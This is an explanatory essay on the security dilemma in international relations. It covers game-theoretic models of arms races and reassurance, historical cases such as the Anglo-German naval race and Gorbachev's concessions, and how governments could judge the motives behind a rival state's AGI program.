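Kydd applied his model to the race between Britain and Germany to build battleships. One German fear, which the historian Jonathan Steinberg called the "Copenhagen complex," was that the Royal Navy would attack the German fleet without warning, as it had attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. The British had to guess how much of the German program came from such fears and how much from ambition.

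Grey, the foreign secretary, discussed both possibilities in Parliament on March 29, 1909. Slantchev's lecture notes, *The Security Dilemma* (2005), reproduce long extracts from the speech. Grey reported that Germans feared a British attack. He called this "a most wild apprehension," but admitted that higher naval spending and debates like this one were bound to encourage it. He said that nothing would reassure Europe more than cuts to both fleets. He didn't blame Germany for refusing a treaty, because Britain could only accept terms that kept its navy superior, and no German government could easily defend such terms to its public. He still asked for the ships because, as he also told the king, a superior German fleet would put Britain's existence at risk.

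Grey knew about German fears and knew that his policy would feed them, but he thought that falling behind was worse. Kydd's model predicts this behavior from a fearful security seeker, whereas Jervis describes a leader who cannot imagine that he frightens anyone. Grey may still have been biased. If he thought German fears were wild, he probably underestimated how many peaceful governments in Germany's place would have built a fleet, and so took the German fleet as stronger evidence of hostile motives than it was.

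Kaiser Wilhelm II tried to allay British suspicion in a *Daily Telegraph* interview, claiming that the German navy was meant for use against Japan and that he had given Britain its winning strategy in the Boer War. Kydd calls these claims preposterous and notes that they worsened relations. Restraint would have been more convincing than words, but it was hard for either side. Britain's governing Liberal Party fought over naval spending during the scare of 1909, and strong opponents of the ships wanted the money for other things.

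The case doesn't show that two security seekers entered a race unintentionally. Kydd acknowledges that many historians see aggressive motives on the European continent before 1914, and Slantchev describes Germany as having embarked on an expansionist program of world power. This is consistent with the model, which requires only that Britain couldn't be sure of Germany's motives. But it makes the race better evidence of how suspicion grows than of how often it is mistaken.

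### How a few aggressive states can make everyone arm

In Kydd's model, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Baliga and Sjöström showed that this result depends on sorting states into a few distinct types. If states instead vary continuously in how costly they find it to arm, and each knows only its own cost, a very small chance of meeting an aggressive state can make an arms race certain.

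The formulas in *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) can be used to work through this with numbers. Suppose a state's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Being armed when the rival isn't brings a gain of 5, and being unarmed when the rival is armed brings a loss of 120. Only 5% of states have costs below 5, and these will arm whatever they expect their rival to do. All other states would prefer that neither side armed.

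A state with a cost of 10 knows there is at least a 5% chance that its rival will arm. By arming, it avoids a 5% chance of losing 120, which is worth 6, and gets a 95% chance of gaining 5, which is worth 4.75. The total, 10.75, is more than its cost, so it arms. So does every state with a cost below 10.75. The chance of facing an armed rival is therefore at least 10.75%, and repeating the calculation shows that states with costs up to about 17 should arm as well. Further rounds raise the share of states that arm to 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69% and 84%, and then to everyone. The leaders work through all of these steps before anyone has built a weapon. Both states arm even though there is about a 90% chance that neither is one of the aggressive 5%.

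A state with a cost of 50 has little to fear from the aggressive 5% alone. It arms because it expects slightly less peaceful states to arm, and those states arm because they expect the same of others. Much of the race therefore comes from states fearing that others will arm out of fear.

The result depends on the size of the loss from being left behind and on how costs are spread across states. If the loss is 80 instead of 120, some states would rather stay unarmed even against an armed rival, and the process stops with 20% of states arming. At 95, it stops with half. If the loss is 120 and the same 5% of states are aggressive, but every other state has a cost of at least 30, the aggressive states can't frighten any of the others into arming, so the process can stop with only the 5% armed. Baliga and Sjöström's general condition is that for any cost, the share of states with costs at or below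 it, multiplied by the loss from being left behind, must be at least as large as that cost. Real governments don't know how their rivals' costs are spread, so the model is better at showing that a race could start this way than at showing that any particular race did.

The race also depends on each state being unsure about the other. If one state's cost were publicly known to be high enough, its rival would have little to fear from it, and both could refrain unless the rival was itself aggressive.

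Talking can help too, which is surprising because every state, even an aggressive one, wants its rival to disarm and might say anything to achieve that. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which messages between the states are still informative. The most aggressive and the most peaceful states both send a friendly message. States in between care most about matching what the other side does, so they send a tough one. If both messages are tough, neither side arms, and if only one is, both do. After two friendly messages, the peaceful states hold back and the aggressive ones arm. The tough messages separate out the in-between states, through which fear had been spreading. If aggressive states are rare enough, the chance of a race falls from certainty to almost nothing.

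They compare these strategies with real negotiations. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year. They treat this proposal as a sincere friendly message. They say Germany's tough line triggered the race, although the two countries had already been racing for years. They count Hitler's signing of the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the German fleet to 35% of Britain's, as an insincere friendly message.

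Acharya and Ramsay are less hopeful about diplomacy. In their model, states are unsure how much attacking first would pay, and each gets a slightly inaccurate estimate. A state whose estimate shows that attacking pays will not cooperate. A state with a slightly lower estimate fears that its rival has the higher one, so it doesn't cooperate either, and the same reasoning extends step by step to every possible estimate. Two states can each be sure that the other is trustworthy, and sure that the other is sure, and still fail to cooperate because of doubts further along the chain. Acharya and Ramsay don't think leaders reason this far, and treat the chain as a metaphor for deep suspicion. In many versions of their game, letting the two sides talk first changes nothing. Talk therefore seems more likely to stop a fear spiral when states doubt each other's motives than when they are unsure about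 the military situation they share.

Fear can also make states less aggressive. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2020) found that if conflict would do it little harm and moving first is a large advantage, a state that expects its rival to fight becomes more inclined to fight. Otherwise, it becomes more inclined to back down.

### How often security seekers fight each other

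In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd concluded that wars between security seekers are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts," especially as information improves. Suppose again that 30% of states are greedy, and that a conflict breaks out whenever either state is greedy or has received a false alarm about a peaceful rival. About 26% of conflicts are between two security seekers if one report in five is wrong, but only about 9% are if one in twenty is wrong. The rest involve at least one greedy state and would still occur with better intelligence.

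Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this reassuring result may not hold when two states deal with each other repeatedly. In their game, a state sometimes mistakes a peaceful act for an aggressive one. Two normal states eventually learn to trust each other if both can see when this has happened, but they may never do so if only the mistaken state knows what it thought it saw. In that case, a state that has acted peacefully and then meets hostility can't tell whether its rival is bad or wrongly believes it was attacked. A single mistake can leave two normal states in permanent conflict, and the probability of this can remain substantial even when mistakes are very rare.

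The model assumes that each state cares only about the current period, so neither will accept a risk today to earn trust that would benefit it later. Kydd examined that possibility in a separate model of reassurance.

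## Can a security-seeking state prove what it wants?

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) asked when a state can convince a rival that it is a security seeker, which he called *reassurance*, if both have good reason to doubt each other's word. He modeled this as a game in which states can take a risk now to earn trust later, and developed the game further in his 2005 book.

A security seeker can announce that it means no harm, but a greedy state would announce the same thing. To convince anyone, the security seeker needs a *costly signal*, an act that carries information about motives because a greedy state would be less willing to take it. The act has to be costly for a state that is pretending, but it doesn't have to hurt an honest one, as Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*.

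### A game in two rounds

Two states play two rounds. In each round they choose at the same moment whether to cooperate, for example by cutting their forces, or to defect, for example by building more. Each knows its own type but not its rival's. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, who tested the game on human players, illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | Both cooperate | Only the rival cooperates | Neither cooperates | Only this state cooperates |
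|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security seeker | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Greedy state | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

A security seeker likes mutual cooperation best, while a greedy state would rather exploit a cooperative rival. The greedy state does better by defecting no matter what the rival does. Both types lose the same amount when a rival exploits them, because greedy states value their safety too.

The table shows the second-round payoffs. Kydd multiplies all of them by a number, α, to get the first-round payoffs. If α is 0.5, the first round matters half as much as the second. *Prior trust*, written *t*, is the probability a state assigns, before any signal, to its rival being a security seeker. For simplicity, both states start with the same *t*.

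In the last round, neither state has a reputation to protect. Greedy states defect, and a security seeker cooperates only if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is at least one half. If *t* is below one half, two security seekers will end up in conflict unless the first round raises their trust. That can happen if security seekers cooperate in the first round and greedy states don't. Game theorists call this *separating*, because each state's action reveals its type. When both types act alike, they are *pooling*, and their actions don't reveal their types.

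### How large a gesture has to be

If the types do separate, two states that both cooperated in the first round cooperate again in the second, and all others defect. This can last only if neither type would gain by acting differently.

A greedy state that imitates a security seeker in the first round gives up α whichever kind of rival it meets. Against a security seeker it gets α instead of 2α, and against another greedy state it gets −α instead of 0. In return, it has a chance *t* of facing a trusting security seeker in the second round, when exploiting that rival is worth 2. Imitation therefore doesn't pay as long as

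α ≥ 2*t*

A security seeker pays less, on average, for the same gesture. It loses α if its rival is greedy, but it gains α if its rival is another security seeker, because it prefers cooperating to taking advantage. Its average cost is (1 − *t*)α − *t*α, or (1 − 2*t*)α. It too has a chance *t* of gaining 2 in the second round, in its case from mutual cooperation. If *t* is one half or more, the gesture is worth making at any stakes. If *t* is below one half, it is worth making as long as

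α ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*)

When trust is one third and the first-round stakes are between 0.67 and 2, security seekers cooperate in the first round and greedy states defect. At stakes of 1, a security seeker expects a total of 0.67 if it cooperates in the first round and 0.33 if it defects, while a greedy state expects 0.33 if it cooperates and 0.67 if it defects. At stakes of 0.4, a greedy state would do better by imitating a security seeker, and at stakes of 3, a security seeker would be too afraid to cooperate.

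| Prior trust | Smallest stakes that separate the types | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | No limit |

A security seeker can always find some gesture that a greedy state would not make, because the same gesture always hurts a greedy state more. Kydd concluded in his book that security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with." Very suspicious states have to start with something small and move on to larger matters once that goes well.

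Distrust does make the window much narrower, though. At a trust of 0.1, stakes of 0.22 would work. If trust is really 0.15, the window runs from 0.30 to 0.43, and a greedy state would copy a gesture with stakes of 0.22. Governments that misjudge the trust between them by five percentage points could miss the window.

Outside the window, the outcome depends on both trust and stakes. When trust is high and the stakes are too low, both types cooperate in the first round, and the greedy states defect in the second. When trust and stakes are both low, greedy states sometimes imitate security-seeking ones, so a friendly gesture raises trust but doesn't prove that a state is security-seeking. When trust is low and the stakes are too high, both types defect from the start.

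### Gorbachev's gestures

Kydd applied the game to the end of the Cold War. When Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, American leaders stood to gain from cooperation if he had changed what the Soviet Union wanted, and to lose from it if he planned to exploit them. *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh 2007) summarizes Kydd's findings. In 1985 Gorbachev proposed a stop to nuclear testing and to the deployment of intermediate-range missiles. He gave up little by making these proposals, and they had little effect on what Americans believed about Soviet motives.

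Later Soviet actions had much more effect. Gorbachev accepted the "zero option," an American demand that both sides give up their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. He withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan, made one-sided cuts to conventional forces, and allowed revolutions to remove the Communist governments of Eastern Europe. An expansionist leader would have been very reluctant to give up Eastern Europe, so letting it go is the clearest example of a gesture that separates security-seeking states from greedy ones. Kydd looked at politicians, commentators and newspaper editorials, and found that trust in the Soviet Union rose across the political spectrum, from the liberal left to conservatives such as President Ronald Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz.

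The timing fits Kydd's theory well, but Reagan and Gorbachev were also meeting in person. Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), argues that leaders often give such meetings more weight than costly signals. She studied American assessments of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Reagan's second term, and British assessments of Nazi Germany, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Leaders tended to rely on vivid personal impressions and their own theories about the adversary, while intelligence agencies concentrated on weapons. She also argues that hawks are less likely to accept even a costly gesture as sincere. They may see it as a trick, or as something the adversary had to do for economic reasons.

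The economic explanation is hard to rule out in Gorbachev's case, because a greedy Soviet Union that could no longer afford its commitments might also have withdrawn. How much a gesture proves depends on what a greedy state facing the same difficulties would have done, and outsiders can only estimate that. Yarhi-Milo did not try to judge whether leaders read their adversaries correctly, so her findings don't show that costly signals are poor evidence. But a security seeker that sends a costly signal can't assume that the other side's leaders will notice it.

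Trust also doesn't guarantee a generous response. Walsh points out that the United States agreed to restructure NATO in ways that would reassure Moscow but offered little economic aid, which arguably mattered more to the Soviet Union and the new governments of Eastern Europe. By then George H. W. Bush was president and the Democrats controlled Congress. They wanted similar things on security, but Bush wanted much smaller economic concessions and could block larger ones. Gorbachev's actions could bring the beliefs of American hawks and doves closer together without resolving their disagreement about who should pay.

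### The game in the laboratory

In an experiment, Yoder and Haynes could vary the stakes and the level of trust to see how people's behavior changed, which historical cases don't allow. They recruited 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, for 18 sessions at Purdue University, and collected 8,046 observations. In each game they paired players at random and gave each player a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being a security seeker. Players knew their own type and the odds for the other player.

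The second round was the same in every game, with a best possible payoff of $1. The first-round stakes were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times as large. After the first round, each player saw what the other had done, guessed the other's type for a 50-cent prize, and reported how confident they were in the guess.

Players generally responded to trust and stakes in the direction Kydd's theory predicts. Security seekers sent under 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If the three levels of trust came up equally often, about half of all players were security seekers, so cooperating at the lowest stakes was only weak evidence that a player was one. Other players' trust rose more after cooperation at higher stakes. Pairs of security seekers cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, since low-stakes cooperation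 convinced few people and few dared to cooperate at high stakes.

Security seekers still succeeded much less often than the game predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, it predicts that every pair of them will cooperate in the second round. With all levels of trust combined, the highest actual rate at any level of stakes was just over 40%, and at high trust it was 54%. At low trust, pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time when stakes were between 0.4 and 1. Part of this range is below the window for a trust of one third, but stakes of 0.8 and 1 are inside it.

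Many security seekers were too cautious. They defected in the first round 43.4% of the time even when cooperating was the better choice, given how other players actually behaved. In one high-trust condition, cooperating was worth an average of $0.91 and defecting $0.65. Fear of losing money may explain some of this, but the cautious players also judged others less accurately. They guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Their trust also rose less when the other player made a friendly gesture.

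One player's caution gives others a reason to be cautious. Suppose a third of players are security seekers, but only 60% of them cooperate in the first round. A player's partner then cooperates in that round only one time in five, as if trust were 0.2. If players cooperate in the second round only when both cooperated in the first, the window falls from 0.67–2 to 0.40–0.67. This may help explain why, in preliminary trials at low trust, reassurance worked best at lower stakes than Yoder and Haynes had expected.

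Yoder and Haynes see the results as a partial defense of *offensive realism*, the view that states must assume the worst about each other. They reject it as an account of what rational states would do, but think it may describe how some leaders behave. Some of their players jumped to worst-case conclusions and others did not, and they suspect that individual temperament, national culture and institutions explain the difference. If so, a state's chance of reassuring its rival depends partly on who governs the rival.

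The percentages shouldn't be applied to governments. A student risked about a dollar, couldn't talk to the other player, and had one round to build trust. A government has advisers and may have years to try several gestures, but it also risks far more if it is wrong. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that officials may be more rational than students. The direction of the results is probably more reliable than the percentages, because players without diplomatic experience still behaved roughly as the theory predicts.

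### Gestures that are too weak or too dangerous

The researchers set the stakes in the experiment, but a real government has to find an act of the right size itself. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that it usually can't, because the acts that would reveal a security seeker's motives tend to leave it more vulnerable to attack.

Montgomery finds only one situation in which a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself, when others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and neither offense nor defense has the advantage. Many scholars thought reassurance would be easiest when others can tell the weapons apart and defense has the advantage. Montgomery argues that these conditions don't help, because greedy states will buy defensive weapons too if defense works better. Buying them then proves little, and a security seeker has to make large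 concessions to stand out. His cases are the naval race between Britain and Germany, Khrushchev's troop cuts, and Gorbachev's arms policies.

Kydd's proof shows that some level of stakes would separate security-seeking states from greedy ones, but not that a government has an act available at that level, so this objection remains. Governments can sometimes create such an act by splitting a large concession into smaller steps, such as withdrawing a few army divisions at a time. This works less well when a commitment is hard to split, or when the first step is so small that a greedy state would take it too.

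Yoder's 2026 article explains why showing goodwill tends to be harder than showing resolve. A leader who intends to fight can promise it in public without risk, because the leader will never have to back down, while a bluffer risks humiliation. Promises of restraint to a rival rarely work as well, since voters are less likely to punish a leader for breaking them. Experiments have found that the penalty is weaker than it is for broken threats, or doesn't exist at all.

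That leaves acts such as cutting forces, passing up easy expansion, or accepting an arms treaty that favors the other side. These can leave an honest state, as well as a dishonest one, weaker against its rival and third countries. When honest states avoid such acts for this reason, dishonest states can pass for honest without making a large sacrifice.

Rivals may also disagree about what a gesture shows. A state can cooperate on trade because trade matters little to its ambitions, yet remain determined to take territory. A greedy state has an incentive to claim that its hostile acts concern only minor issues and that its friendly acts show its wider aims. Yoder still thinks reassurance is possible, but a rising state's restraint may also end once it is strong, and the power AGI could bring would make that problem worse.

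### What talk can do

Governments that avoid large gestures because they are dangerous may not be able to settle their doubts by talking instead. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, states are unsure how much they would gain by attacking first, and talk often changes nothing because every state wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself. The most worried state that would still cooperate after an exchange of friendly messages sends the same message as a slightly more worried state that has decided to defect, since both want their rival to cooperate. The message therefore can't reassure the rival that its sender will cooperate. Acharya and Ramsay proved this for several forms of communication, including one in which both states can send either of two messages and mutual cooperation is only slightly better than taking advantage of a cooperative rival.

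Acharya and Ramsay say their model fits the situation before the First World War better than the situation before the Second. Governments before the First were unsure about the military advantage of attacking, while the main question before the Second was what Germany wanted. Yoder and Haynes reply that the model includes only messages that a state gives up nothing to send, so it can't refute Kydd's argument about costly signals. Acharya and Ramsay themselves suspect that costly signals would often work. But the doubts in their setting are mainly about the military situation, so a gesture that proved only good motives might not be enough. A gesture that visibly made a first strike less useful would be better.

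Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, is more optimistic about talk. In his model of a crisis, a threatened state can fight or back down, but it can also find new allies, build arms or strike first. Words alone can then still change what states believe about each other's intentions, presumably because sounding hostile invites a harmful response. Trager also found that determined states may choose to stay silent, and that war can follow even when speaking openly would have prevented it. Talk therefore seems more useful for revealing hostility than for proving its absence.

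### Can great powers ever know?

In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), Rosato argues that great powers can't become confident that their peers are peaceful. Even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against major rivals, and they can lie about them. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination, and intelligence officers assessing a current rival have much less evidence.

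Rosato adds that knowing a state's motives would not reveal its plans, since a security seeker may decide that eliminating its rivals is the safest course. Glaser's reply to Schweller made a similar point about frightened neighbors. In Kydd's game, a security seeker that distrusts its rival defects just as a greedy state does, so reassurance works only if each state believes that the other wants only security and also trusts it.

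Rosato thinks a state's behavior reveals little about its intentions. Great powers rarely make meaningful arms cuts, because cuts leave them vulnerable and suggest a lack of resolve. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 failed to agree on which weapons were defensive. International institutions have rarely been able to punish powerful members. A peaceful state may even act aggressively to deter others. Above all, Rosato shares Jervis's concern that a rival's intentions can change. He concluded that "great power conflict is destiny" for the United States and China if China's rise continued.

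Rosato's book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* extends this pessimism to supposed cases of mutual trust, such as Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906. In his 2026 article, Rosato argues that the structure of international politics explains the security dilemma better than the balance between offense and defense does. If he is right, even a large shift toward defensive weapons would not free great powers from the dilemma.

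Glaser and Kydd were among the scholars who replied to Rosato in an exchange titled *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). One answer to Rosato follows from Kydd's game, in which a security seeker needs only enough confidence to make the risk of cooperating worthwhile. With the payoffs above, that threshold is one half. Rosato gives good reasons to think certainty is out of reach, but they don't show that a state's confidence can never pass the threshold. Yoder and Haynes make the related point that rational states can't simply ignore informative signals and assume the worst.

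As in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, a state needs more confidence when it has more to lose. If the loss from exploitation in the table were 9 instead of 1, a security seeker would need 90% confidence before cooperating in the last round. With trust at one third, the window for a first-round gesture would shrink from 0.67–2 to about 0.105–0.118. Reassurance would still be possible in theory, but the states would have almost no room for error. Rosato's pessimism is therefore most convincing where one mistake could end a state's independence, and less convincing in disputes where it could recover.

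The Soviet withdrawals also count against Rosato's claim about behavior, since they show that a great power can make large sacrifices and change its rival's beliefs. But one case can't show how often this is possible. Gorbachev also could not promise that his successors would share his aims. Kydd's game leaves out this part of Rosato's argument because it holds each state's type fixed.

Some gestures partly solve this problem because their effects outlast the leader who makes them. After Soviet forces left Eastern Europe, a more aggressive successor would have had to send them back before threatening Western Europe from there, and NATO would probably have seen them coming. The withdrawal protected the West even if its judgment of Soviet motives later proved wrong, in a way that a speech by Gorbachev, however sincere, could not have.

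## What evidence could show the motives behind an AGI program?

Sacrifices as large as the Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe are rare, so a government watching a rival's AGI program will usually have to judge from smaller signs, such as who pays for the program, how secret it is, and how the rival answers an offer of inspection. The government can use Bayes' rule to weigh each sign, just as Kydd's model uses it to work out how much suspicion a buildup should cause. An observation is evidence of greed only if greedy states are more likely than security seekers to produce it.

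Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be greedy or security-seeking and proposes mutual inspection of large data centers. It estimates that 40% of security seekers and 10% of greedy states would accept. Out of 100 rivals of each type, 40 security seekers and 10 greedy states accept, so acceptance lowers the probability of greed from 0.5 to 10/50, or 0.2. Refusal changes the estimate less, raising it to 90/150, or 0.6, because 60 security seekers and 90 greedy states refuse. A government that treated every refusal as proof of greed would be wrong in 40% of those cases. If both types accepted equally often, the reply would not change the probability.

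The same calculation is easier to repeat with odds:

odds of greed after the sign = odds before × (chance that a greedy state shows it / chance that a security seeker shows it)

The ratio in brackets is 1/4 for acceptance and 1.5 for refusal. When signs are independent, a government can multiply their ratios. Three signs, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise an estimate of 0.5 to 0.77. But signs often have a common cause. If a decision to put the program under the defense ministry brought military money, secrecy and armed guards, the three signs should count as one, and the estimate should be 0.6.

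A government also has to observe the sign correctly. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) imagines American officials noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead in AI, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Errors like this weaken even good evidence. Suppose 60% of greedy states and 20% of security seekers would take some step, so that seeing a rival take it raises the probability that the rival is greedy from 0.5 to 0.75. If intelligence reports about the step are wrong one time in four, a report that the rival has taken it raises the probability to only 0.61.

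These percentages are invented, and there have been too few AGI programs for any government to look up real ones. Officials can still ask whether a greedy or a security-seeking rival would be more likely to do what they have observed, and whether the difference is large.

### Signs from the program itself

Almost everything outsiders might notice about an AGI program has both an innocent and a hostile explanation.

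| What outsiders see | Why a security seeker might do it | Why a greedy state might do it |
|---|---|---|
| A program exists | It fears falling behind, or wants economic growth | It wants the power to conquer or coerce |
| The military pays | It needs to defend itself against AI-assisted attacks | It wants weapons for expansion |
| Firms pay | They expect profits | The state plans to take over the results later |
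| Secrecy and hardened sites | It fears theft and sabotage | It wants to hide a bid for dominance |
| Ties to offensive weapons | It has distant allies to defend, or deters by threatening a counterattack | It plans to use them |
| Open release of models | It is willing to share the technology | It wants foreign users, and keeps better models private |
| Limits on military use | It wants to reduce a shared danger | It expects rivals to comply while it cheats |
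| Refusal of inspections | Inspectors might steal secrets or pick targets | Inspectors might uncover its plans |
| Peaceful statements | It means them | It wants rivals to relax |

The existence of a program is almost no evidence of a state's motives. If 95% of security seekers and 99% of greedy states would start a program when able, seeing one raises the probability that a state is greedy only from 0.5 to 0.51. Seeing a capable state hold back would lower it to 0.17, but under these assumptions very few would hold back.

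The source of a program's funding is somewhat more useful evidence, although its meaning depends on how the country usually pays for new technology. Military funding is more suspicious where private investors would gladly have paid for the same work. Commercial funding is only weakly reassuring, for a reason the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025). They expect rivals to notice major AI breakthroughs because private firms lead the work and publicize it. But they warn that a government could use this visible commercial activity to hide military work, and that this possibility could itself create suspicion.

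Greedy and security-seeking states both have strong reasons to keep an AGI program secret. Arnold expects extreme secrecy and intensive counterespionage from any state that believes superintelligence would bring global dominance. He adds that a state might spread false information to seem further behind than it is, so that rivals see no need for sabotage. A frightened security seeker could do this as readily as a greedy state. The kind of information a state hides may therefore reveal more about its motives than the amount. A security seeker has good reason to conceal the design of its models, which a thief could copy. It has less reason to conceal who controls the program and what rules they follow, since it wants rivals to know its aims are limited.

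Burying or fortifying data centers is better evidence of fear than of greed, because in Glaser's typology insecure states have a reason to do it whether or not they are greedy. Evidence of fear still matters to a government deciding whether to make threats. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that most measures to protect AI against attack add little offensive power. Such measures should alarm a neighbor less than new missiles would.

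Ties between AI and offensive weapons would be stronger evidence of greed if outsiders could identify those ties. But a model that finds software flaws can help a state repair its own networks or break into someone else's. As Glaser argued, even a clearly offensive weapon suggests greed mainly when defensive weapons would have kept the state safe.

A state that wanted a monopoly on AGI would be reluctant to release its most capable model openly, for anyone to download and run, so doing so is evidence against that aim. Releasing an older or less capable model is much weaker evidence, because a developer that is behind can use it to win customers from the leader. Outsiders therefore need to know whether the developer is holding back a better model and who decided on the release. If a firm released the model for its own reasons, the release is evidence of the government's motives only if officials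 understood what the firm was giving away and could have stopped it.

A promise never to use AI in a certain weapon is also weak evidence of motive if nobody can check it, because greedy and security-seeking states can both make it. The same is true if the state can't build the weapon, because it gives up nothing by renouncing it. A limit is better evidence when the state could build the weapon, the weapon would be useful mainly for conquest, and it would be hard to build in secret later.

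Leaders' peaceful statements abroad are weak evidence because greedy and security-seeking leaders both make them. Aggressive statements at home are better evidence, but a leader may exaggerate a foreign threat or a national ambition to get a budget approved. Mueller notes that AI companies and individuals have strong incentives to exaggerate what AGI could do, because this attracts investment. Talk of dominating the world through AI may therefore be an attempt to win funding. Statements that lose the speaker support are more informative, such as telling nationalist followers that a disputed territory can wait. Private instructions that foreign spies obtain are also more informative, provided nobody meant for the spies to find them.

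Any of these signs can lose its value once a rival learns that others are watching for it, though costly signals are the most likely to keep their value. Suppose the government in the opening example announces that it will lift trade restrictions on any state that accepts inspection. If 30% of greedy states now accept instead of 10%, while security seekers accept as often as before, acceptance lowers the probability that a state is greedy only to 0.43.

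### Why inspection is a weak test for AI

A security seeker's willingness to accept inspection depends on what inspectors would learn besides what they came to check. Vaynman and Volpe think AI inspectors would learn far too much. They place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's civilian and military uses look nearly identical and the technology is also used across much of the economy and the armed forces. The similarity means inspectors need deep access to tell whether a state is cheating. Since the technology is so widely used, that access exposes commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement.

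Nuclear technology shares the first problem, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear work takes place in fairly few specialized facilities, and Vaynman and Volpe point out that international inspectors could visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces. Checking an AI model, however, might require access to its algorithms, its training data and information about how its owner uses it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, at least for the large general-purpose models on which other systems depend.

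This affects what a government can learn from a refusal. The middle row below repeats the earlier example, and the other two vary how much an inspection exposes.

| Secrets exposed | Security seekers that accept | Greedy states that accept | Probability of greed after acceptance | After refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 5% | 2% | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Some | 40% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Few | 80% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

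Refusing an inspection that would expose many secrets reveals almost nothing about a government's motives, because nearly every government would refuse. A refusal is more concerning when the inspection would expose few secrets, since a security seeker would have little reason to object. A government that wants to learn its rival's motives should therefore propose the least intrusive inspection that could still catch serious cheating, rather than demand access to everything, which the rival would probably refuse whatever its motives.

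Vaynman and Volpe propose making AI's military uses easier to recognize instead of trying to limit AI itself. They argue that governments have shaped *distinguishability* before, often for unrelated reasons. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while keeping space rockets above ground and designing them to carry heavy payloads. These changes let outsiders tell the two apart, though that was not their purpose.

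Unless governments act, AI will tend to make military and civilian technology harder to tell apart. Armies can quickly turn commercial drones into weapons, as they did in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and Vaynman and Volpe think AI could cut the time this takes from months to hours. A crewless warship would need no living quarters, so a cargo ship with missile launchers might look much like any other.

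To counter this, they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would put verifiable digital marks in military AI systems, run them on distinct hardware or separate networks, and make the systems' decisions easier for people to audit. Inspectors would regularly check for these features. Other states would have to meet the same standards to buy advanced military AI from members. Companies might join to gain access to government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets.

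The cartel would help inspectors find military systems, but it wouldn't directly show what their owners wanted. A marked system could be used to guard a border or plan an invasion. Cheating would be better evidence of motives, because a state that had agreed to mark its military systems would find it harder to explain a hidden one innocently than if it had never agreed. Vaynman and Volpe make the related point that Iran found it harder to conceal nuclear work because it had accepted inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

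Vaynman and Volpe note that the proposal also depends on three demanding conditions. The first state to reach AGI must not gain an overwhelming ability to eliminate its adversaries, hiding military systems among civilian ones must not bring a large or lasting advantage, and the rules must not force companies to reveal damaging secrets. The first condition would fail if AGI could give its owner a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lasting lead large enough to let it impose its will on every rival. The cartel is therefore least likely to work in that case, which is also when other states would most want to know the owner's motives.

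### Evidence from the rest of a state's conduct

If an AGI program reveals little about a rival's motives, a government can look at the rival's other behavior. In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), Kydd argued that security seekers can usually recognize one another, and he pointed to a state's ideology, its treatment of minorities, its conduct toward weak neighbors, and its arms policy as evidence.

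An ideology that calls for ruling other peoples or converting them by force gives a state a reason to expand that is unrelated to safety. A powerful state's treatment of minorities and weak neighbors is also useful evidence, because they usually can't threaten it. If it dominates them anyway, fear is a less convincing explanation than it would be for hostility toward an equal. A state that could easily dominate them but doesn't is passing up something a greedy state would want. Arms policy is also evidence, for the reasons given earlier.

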